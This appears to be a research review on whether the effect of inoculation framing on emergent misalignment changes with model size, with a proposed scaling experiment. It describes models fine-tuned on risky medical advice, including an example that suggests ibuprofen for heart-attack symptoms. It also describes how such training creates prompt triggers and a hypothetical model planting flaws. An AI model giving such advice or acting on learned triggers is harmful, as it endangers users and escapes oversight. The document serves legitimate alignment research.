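Very few experiments have varied both the framing and the size of the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* covers the widest range of sizes, testing one method on Nemotron 3 mixture-of-experts models with 30, 120 and 550 billion total parameters.

### A label defined by earlier documents

In this method, the model learns what the framing means during midtraining, a stage of further training on documents between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. It then sees the framing in a later stage. The midtraining documents describe a special mode in which an AI assistant misbehaves so that researchers can study it. In one document, a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm asks what to do, and the assistant suggests rest and ibuprofen. A researcher's note adds that outside this mode the assistant would tell the user to get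 urgent medical care.

The mode's name is a neologism, a new token that gets its meaning only from the documents. Training excludes the loss on predicting this token, so the model learns to respond to it but not to write it.

For the 120B model, the researchers mixed about 300 million tokens of these documents with the same amount of pretraining data. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the mode, and finally on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gives risky medical, financial or sports advice. Each risky conversation had a system prompt that used one of 64 wordings to place the assistant in the mode. These conversations didn't explain the mode, so the model could use the framing's meaning only through out-of-context reasoning.

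The test prompt was simply "You are an AI assistant." The researchers measured how often the model gave risky advice on 280 new questions, and how often it misbehaved on average across six broader tests, such as questions about its goals. A comparison model had the same system prompts in fine-tuning but no documents about the mode. Its rates were 49% for risky advice and 41% on the broader tests, against 21% and 17% for the model trained on the documents. Before the risky conversations, the rates had been 0% and 2%. Frame uptake is therefore:

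U (risky advice) = 1 − (0.21 − 0) / (0.49 − 0) = 0.57

U (broader tests) = 1 − (0.17 − 0.02) / (0.41 − 0.02) = 0.62

An ordinary inoculation prompt did better on risky advice and about equally well on the broader tests.

When the researchers put the special token back in the prompt, misalignment rose to roughly the comparison model's level. This fits the documents, which describe the mode as the place for misbehaviour. But "You are an AI assistant in sandbox mode" also raised risky advice, from 21% to 38%, although the documents don't imply that other modes should have this effect. The word "quarantine", part of the token's name, raised it to 51%.

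Some of the protection also did not depend on the documents describing misbehaviour. In control documents, the special mode made the assistant steer every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These controls still reduced risky advice by about 9 points, compared with 32 for documents about misbehaviour, and misalignment on the broader tests by about 13 points, compared with 20. About two thirds of the benefit on the broader tests could therefore come from conditioning on an unfamiliar label.

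### Results at 30B and 550B

The method did not work consistently in the 30B model. In the 550B model, misalignment on the broader tests fell significantly, but risky advice did not fall notably. At 550B, unlike at 120B, documents about safe behaviour worked about as well as documents about misbehaviour. The framing's meaning may therefore have contributed little to the improvement in the largest model.

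The researchers conclude that model scale is not the most salient factor, since the middle size did best. This fits the results, but size could still matter, because they chose the number and type of documents using the 120B model and then applied the same settings to the other two. The table shows how much the number of documents affects uptake at 120B, with uptake calculated as above.

| Documents used at 120B | Risky advice | Broader tests | U, risky advice | U, broader tests |
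| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300M tokens, main model | 21% | 17% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 300M tokens, new sample of documents | 26% | 19% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 1.8B tokens | 38% | 26% | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Using six times as many documents cut uptake for risky advice by more than half. The researchers suggest that with too many documents, the examples of misbehaviour become more salient to the model than the condition attached to them. If the best amount differs between sizes, using 300 million tokens for all three could hide a benefit in the 30B and 550B models. The first two rows also differ by 0.10 in uptake for risky advice, although the method and number of tokens were the same. The published error bars don't capture this variation because they reflect differences between five styles of training answer, such as German and rhyming verse, and not between repeated midtraining runs.

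The researchers don't state the rates for the 30B and 550B models in the text, so the same calculation can't be done for those sizes. The qualitative pattern doesn't steadily rise or fall with model size.

### A purpose learned before neutral examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, used midtraining to explain examples that have no framing of their own. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, the clerk follows a Charter with seven rules about which crews qualify and which take precedence. The rules ignore price, but they require, for instance, that a crew have enough skill for the voyage and that crews with fewer voyages that year come first. In another set, the clerk always picks the cheapest crew. Control models trained on unrelated documents.

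After general instruction training, all the models trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the Charter and the price favoured the same crew. The answers gave no reasons, so the examples fitted both motives equally well. Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the Charter and the price favoured different crews.

The Charter documents do the job of a stated purpose, although no example contains one. The last column shows the share of cheapest-crew choices that they removed:

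share removed = 1 − (rate after Charter documents) / (rate after unrelated documents)

This resembles frame uptake with a starting rate of zero. The true starting rate means little here, because the control models often gave unreadable answers before they had seen any assignments.

| Model | Tokens of documents | Follows Charter: Charter documents | Follows Charter: unrelated documents | Picks cheapest: Charter documents | Picks cheapest: unrelated documents | Share removed |
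| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50M | 12% | 9% | 80% | 84% | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50M | 65% | 22% | 29% | 69% | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50M | 62% | 26% | 32% | 66% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190M | 75% | 43% | 20% | 47% | 0.57 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110B in total | 190M | 90% | 37% | 7% | 55% | 0.87 |

Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect is absent below a certain size and consistent above it. The increase in the effect from 4B to 12B supports this, but the effect doesn't grow from 12B to 27B. With 19 million tokens, the share removed was 0.42 at 12B and 0.22 at 27B. GLM-4.5-Air has the largest share, but it comes from another developer and is a mixture-of-experts model, so size may not be the reason.

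Each figure also comes from a single training run. The four 27B control models differed only in how many unrelated documents they had trained on, yet their rates of picking the cheapest crew ranged from 47% to 66%. If the control in the fourth row had a rate of 66%, the share removed would have been 0.70 instead of 0.57.

The 4B model could learn the task, since it followed the Charter at least 94% of the time when the examples explicitly favoured doing so. But its failure began before fine-tuning, because the documents had not given it a clear preference. Before it saw any assignments, the model trained on Charter documents followed the Charter 13% of the time and picked the cheapest crew 9% of the time, compared with 16% and 14% after documents about price. The 12B model already leaned towards the motive in its documents at that stage.

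One result from Baines and colleagues suggests that midtraining did influence the 4B model, although they describe it as never influenced. When 2% of the assignments favoured the Charter over price, the 4B model midtrained on 50 million tokens of Charter documents followed the Charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the control. The model may have learned something from the documents that it could use only with a hint, much as a later reward brought out what LLaMA-1 7B had learned about Pangolin.

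### Examples that contradict the purpose

Greater size gave little protection against a few training examples that contradicted the Charter. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with cases where the answer was the cheapest crew even though the Charter favoured another. Charter-following fell from 65% to 9% in the 12B model, from 75% to 5% in the 27B model and from 90% to 13% in GLM-4.5-Air. The control models trained on the same mixture followed the Charter 5 to 10% of the time.

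Only the 164 examples show which motive the developer wants, because the other 98% fit both. A model that inferred purpose well might give those 164 a lot of weight, so losing the midtrained motive isn't necessarily a sign of poor inference.

In the opposite direction, after documents about price and 2% of examples favouring the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air still picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for its control. The 12B and 27B models were within 6 percentage points of their controls. The larger model may retain a motive more strongly, but it didn't do so for the Charter.

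Another experiment tested whether the documents could extend the Charter beyond the rules that the examples demonstrated. Two of the seven rules never decided an assignment during fine-tuning. With 190 million tokens of documents, the rate of following these two rules rose from 26% to 37% in the 27B model and from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air. The gain is about three times as large in the larger model, but the same caveats apply. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of Python, the use of undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning at all three sizes tested (Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.5-Air).

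Worked examples in the documents also mattered. When Baines and colleagues removed them all and left only descriptions of the Charter, the 12B model followed the Charter 37% of the time instead of 65%. A stated purpose in a training prompt is usually just a description, so it may have a weaker effect than documents that also give examples.

Baines and colleagues tested framing inside the assignments only on the 12B model. They wrapped its training answers in phrases such as "AI dispatch clerk online." or in a sign-off that mentioned the Charter, and neither had a strong effect. They tried reminders at test time only on the 27B model, where nothing except the full set of rules significantly increased Charter-following.

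### Inoculation prompts from 6.9 to 32 billion parameters

Ordinary inoculation prompts state the framing directly. The one comparison within a model family comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, which trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dangerous advice about extreme sports, with a prompt that described the harmful behaviour. When tested without the prompt, all three models were almost never misaligned. If plain training had a clear effect, uptake was close to 1 at both Qwen sizes, so the larger model had little room to do better.

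With the prompt restored, misalignment ranged from 28.9% to 40.4% across the three models, so the two Qwen models differed by at most 11.5 points. If each rate is based on 40 answers, a gap of up to about 21 points could easily arise by chance. The trigger was also easy to remove at both sizes. Briefly training each model on fewer than 200 of its own answers, written without the prompt and then paired with it, cut the restored misalignment by at least 96%.

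It is less clear that the prompt's meaning mattered. A control prompt that named only the topic, sports advice, left a similar gap between the two test conditions. The researchers take this as evidence that the description of harm creates the trigger, but the result seems to suggest that any consistent prompt could create one.

The 6.9B models in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* are evidence against any claim that framing needs a very large model. Strong inoculation cut their misalignment from at least 6.6% to at most 0.3%. Assuming a starting rate of zero, uptake is at least 1 − 0.3/6.6 = 0.95. The least favourable ends of the 95% intervals give 1 − 0.7/5.3 = 0.87. A higher starting rate would increase both figures.

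These models are much smaller than the 30B Nemotron, in which inoculation midtraining mostly failed. The results may differ because an inoculation prompt states what the framing means, whereas the 30B Nemotron and the 4B Gemma had to recover the meaning from documents they had trained on earlier. For that harder task, the two midtraining studies don't point to the same minimum size, since the 12B Gemma succeeded and the 30B Nemotron mostly didn't. The Nemotron may be the smaller of the two by active parameters, but the documents, tasks and training settings also differed.

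## What results from small models can predict

Most framing experiments use models of around 8 billion parameters, but developers want to apply the results to models many times larger. To do that, they need to know how the effect of framing changes with model size, which nobody has measured well. Even the best-known size trend in related research is less certain than it looks.

### How much 13 models can show

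Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of r = 0.67 between model size and misalignment after training on insecure code, using N = 13 models. A correlation can't exceed 1, so its sampling error is lopsided. The Fisher transformation converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ × ln(1.67 / 0.33) = 0.811

standard error of z = 1 / √(N − 3) = 1 / √10 = 0.316

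95% interval for z = 0.811 ± 1.96 × 0.316 = 0.19 to 1.43

Converting back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.89 for the correlation. Size could therefore account for between 4% and 79% of the variation in misalignment.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 13 models as independent. Eight of them appear to form four pairs that share a pretrained model, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version. If each pair counted once, N would be 9 and the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.92.

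The correlation also depends on the four models with 200 billion parameters or more. Removing only DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o leaves a correlation of nearly 0.7, because Qwen3-235B and the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 are still in the sample. Removing all four leaves a correlation of about 0.3, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.80.

A correlation doesn't distinguish a gradual trend from a threshold either. Suppose the alignment delta were exactly 0 in the nine smaller models and exactly 2 in the four larger ones. Size would make no difference within either group, yet r would be 0.82. A study limited to the smaller models would find no effect of size, even if it tested a hundred more of them. Frame uptake could also have a threshold. If only models above 200B inferred what the class framing implies, experiments at 8B and 32B would show the same low uptake and suggest that size doesn't matter.

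### Other differences between small and large models

Training settings are probably the easiest difference to overlook. For example, inoculation midtraining worked best at 120B, the model size at which the researchers had tuned its settings.

A small change in settings can even reverse a comparison at a single size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The first dataset gave better results at one learning rate, and the second did at a slightly higher one. They explain this with the effect of one training step on the test loss:

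change in test loss ≈ −η × a + (η² / 2) × c

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training gradient agrees with the test gradient, and c measures how sharply the test loss curves in the direction of the step. In an invented example, one dataset has a = 1 and c = 8, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 2. The first reduces the loss more at η = 0.01 (0.0096 against 0.0079), but the second reduces it more at η = 0.1 (0.07 against 0.06). Framed and unframed examples are also different datasets, so giving both the same learning rate doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

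Wang and colleagues recommend very low learning rates for small test runs. At such a rate, the ranking of 23 datasets in the 125M model had a correlation above 0.95 with their ranking in a fully tuned 1B model. But this approach may not suit framing experiments. GPT-4o lost most of its emergent misalignment when fine-tuned at 3% of the default learning rate, and a small model might likewise show too little misalignment for U to be informative.

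Poorly chosen training settings also seem to harm small models more than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. With only four settings per size, they couldn't see the usual smooth relationship between size and loss, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. These models are far smaller than those in framing experiments, and fine-tuning may be less sensitive to settings than pretraining. Still, if every model gets the same settings, a trend across sizes could simply reflect how well those settings suit each size.

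Better tuning doesn't remove the other confounds:

- **Model family.** Gemma models are harder to misalign than Qwen or Llama models.
- **Total and active parameters.** By active parameters, DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks below a 70B Llama.
- **Prior knowledge.** Small models may have shown no implicit meta-learning because they knew too little about famous people.
- **Initial alignment.** Models that start out better aligned lose more alignment in fine-tuning.
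- **Progress on the task.** DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly mastered insecure code after about a fifth of its training.

Differences between datasets can mislead in a similar way. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B Qwen model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples and to resist being misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

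### Trends that change direction

Even a trend free of these confounds may not continue in larger models. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, gave awards to 11 tasks based on results from models with up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested models with up to 540 billion in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. Performance kept falling on only four of the tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite reversal, in which resistance to instructions hidden in a prompt improved with model size and then got worse.

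Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it. They did not test this explanation, but it shows how the framing "do this whenever you can" could mislead an experimenter. A small model might ignore the instruction, giving an uptake of 0. A medium-sized one might learn it as a trigger and behave well on neutral prompts, giving an uptake near 1. A large one might infer a standing policy of planting flaws, giving a negative uptake, so extrapolating from the two smaller models would predict the wrong sign.

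Irregular trends are also common in ordinary capability tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. The same task could also follow different patterns in two studies. One reading-comprehension test showed no trend in one study because the models' pretraining losses were too similar, but showed a trend in another study with a wider range of losses. Framing experiments at 7B, 8B and 14B have the same problem of comparing models that are too similar.

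*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in more recent work. On one set of problems, small models average 66.1% and large ones 41.5%, and it also finds the reversal within model families. The set contains only problems that showed inverse scaling, so the figures don't indicate how common the effect is.

### What small models can predict

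Predicting which of two options will work better is easier than predicting by how much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes the two as decision accuracy and prediction error. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured decision accuracy by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. The ranking of the datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets at 1 billion about 80% of the time. Fitting a curve through several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

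If framing works similarly, an 8B model could give useful evidence about which of two framings to use at 50B, even if it is a poor guide to the exact uptake. The analogy is optimistic, because the datasets were for pretraining, the larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one, and one prediction in five was wrong. Framing is also a change in the data. Lourie and colleagues restrict their case for small experiments to changes in the model, and warn that changes in the data are harder to extrapolate.

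Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability a small model gives to the right answer often predicts a larger model's performance better than the small model's accuracy does. A framing experiment could likewise measure the probability a small model gives to harmful answers. That probability may change before the model writes many of them.

Experiments on small models are also easier to repeat because each run takes less compute. When the fine-tuning dataset is fixed, compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so one run at 70B takes about as much as nine at 8B. The saving is greater in pretraining, where larger models usually train on more text. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one 1B run takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters.

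Open weights are another advantage, because they let an experimenter save the model at any point in training, read its probabilities and examine its internal activity. Schreiber and Goldstein could not find out when during training GPT-4o became misaligned, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model.

Several effects seen in small models also appear in large ones. Bad medical advice misaligns models from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and fixed instructions can become triggers in both a 1B Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that models of different sizes also behave similarly in pretraining. Small models eventually predict longer word sequences almost as well as large ones do, but their predictions stay more closely tied to single words and short sequences.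 If this carries over to fine-tuning, small models may be more likely to respond to a framing's wording than to its meaning.

A positive result in a small model is decent evidence that the effect can occur in a larger one. A negative result is much weaker evidence that it can't, especially if the small model lacks a skill that the framing requires. For example, the 4B Gemma model learned almost nothing usable from documents about the Charter, but the 12B model learned something usable. A prediction is more credible if the small model already responds to the framing when it appears in the prompt, if models of several sizes give the same result, and if the target model is not much larger than those tested.

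### The unknown size of closed models

Developers of the most capable closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell how far results from small models must be extrapolated to apply to them. The figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is a 2024 estimate by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The title of his article, "Frontier language models have become much smaller", also suggests that a newer model isn't necessarily larger.

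Suppose uptake is 0.40 at 8B parameters and rises by 0.10 with each tenfold increase in size. It would then be 0.54 at 200B and 0.64 at 2T. These predictions would be uncertain even if the trend were known exactly.

### An experiment that would measure the trend

The Qwen2.5 family would suit such an experiment, because its developers released pretrained versions from 0.5B to 72B, none of them a mixture of experts. An experimenter could take the 1.5B, 7B, 32B and 72B models and give them all the same instruction tuning, which would reduce differences in initial alignment. The fine-tuning data would be bad medical advice. Each model would train on three versions with identical answers:

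- **Plain:** the user only asks the medical question.
- **Framed:** the user adds, in varied wording, that the answer is for an exercise in which medical students find the mistakes.
- **Scrambled:** the user's message contains the same added words in random order.

The scrambled version keeps the length and vocabulary of the framing but removes most of its meaning. Subtracting its uptake from that of the framed version gives the part that depends on meaning:

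U_framed − U_scrambled = (T_scrambled − T_framed) / (T_plain − T_0)

With rates of 0% before training, 30% after plain training, 24% after scrambled and 12% after framed, uptake is 0.6 for the framed version and 0.2 for the scrambled one, so meaning accounts for the difference of 0.4. But scrambled text is odd and might itself make a strong trigger. A fourth version with a fluent but irrelevant sentence would help to check this.

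The experimenter should choose the learning rate separately for each size and version, using the loss on held-out medical answers and without looking at the misalignment results. Large models usually start with a lower loss, so matching the final loss would give them less training. It is better to compare models when each has achieved, say, 90% of its possible reduction in loss. Also comparing them after equal numbers of steps would show how much of any trend comes from faster learning.

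The experimenter should run the design once with a shared set of answers and once with answers each model wrote itself, matched for length.

Each version also needs several random seeds. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, only one set of documents contained misalignment in every run, and ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Five seeds would mean 60 runs for the main experiment, plus tuning runs.

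The tests would use neutral prompts, cued prompts and new situations. In one new situation, the model could mark a student's essay that repeats an error from the training answers. A model that had learned the errors as good advice would miss the error. The untrained model at each size should take the same tests, including the medical questions with the framing attached, to show how strongly the framing elicits bad advice. More than one AI judge should rate the answers, because the two that Schreiber and Goldstein compared agreed only moderately.

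The main result would be the slope b in U = a + b × log₁₀(size), the change in uptake (U) for each tenfold increase in parameters. The table shows the slopes that would support each view when the models have made equal progress on the task.

| View | Framed, neutral prompts | Scrambled, neutral prompts | Framed, cued prompts | Score in new situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger models internalise framing more | Positive | Near zero | Positive | Rises |
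| Larger models learn more exact triggers | Positive | Positive | Zero or negative | No clear rise |
| Larger models only learn the task faster | Near zero, but not after equal steps | Near zero | Near zero | No clear rise |
| Larger models treat the framing as a pretext | Negative | Near zero | Negative | Falls |
| Size makes no difference | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | No clear rise |

The smaller-update account also predicts a positive slope in the first column, so testing that account requires the untrained models' responses to the framing.

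If the misalignment rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the average rates are those in the example above, five seeds would give the slope a 95% margin of about ±0.10. One seed would give ±0.22, which is wide enough to hide most plausible trends. If the five-seed line were extended to larger models, the margin for the average uptake would be about ±0.13 at 200 billion parameters and ±0.22 at 2 trillion. Those margins hold only if the line stays straight beyond 72B, which the experiment could not test. If there were a threshold at 200B, the prediction would be wrong however many seeds the experimenter ran.
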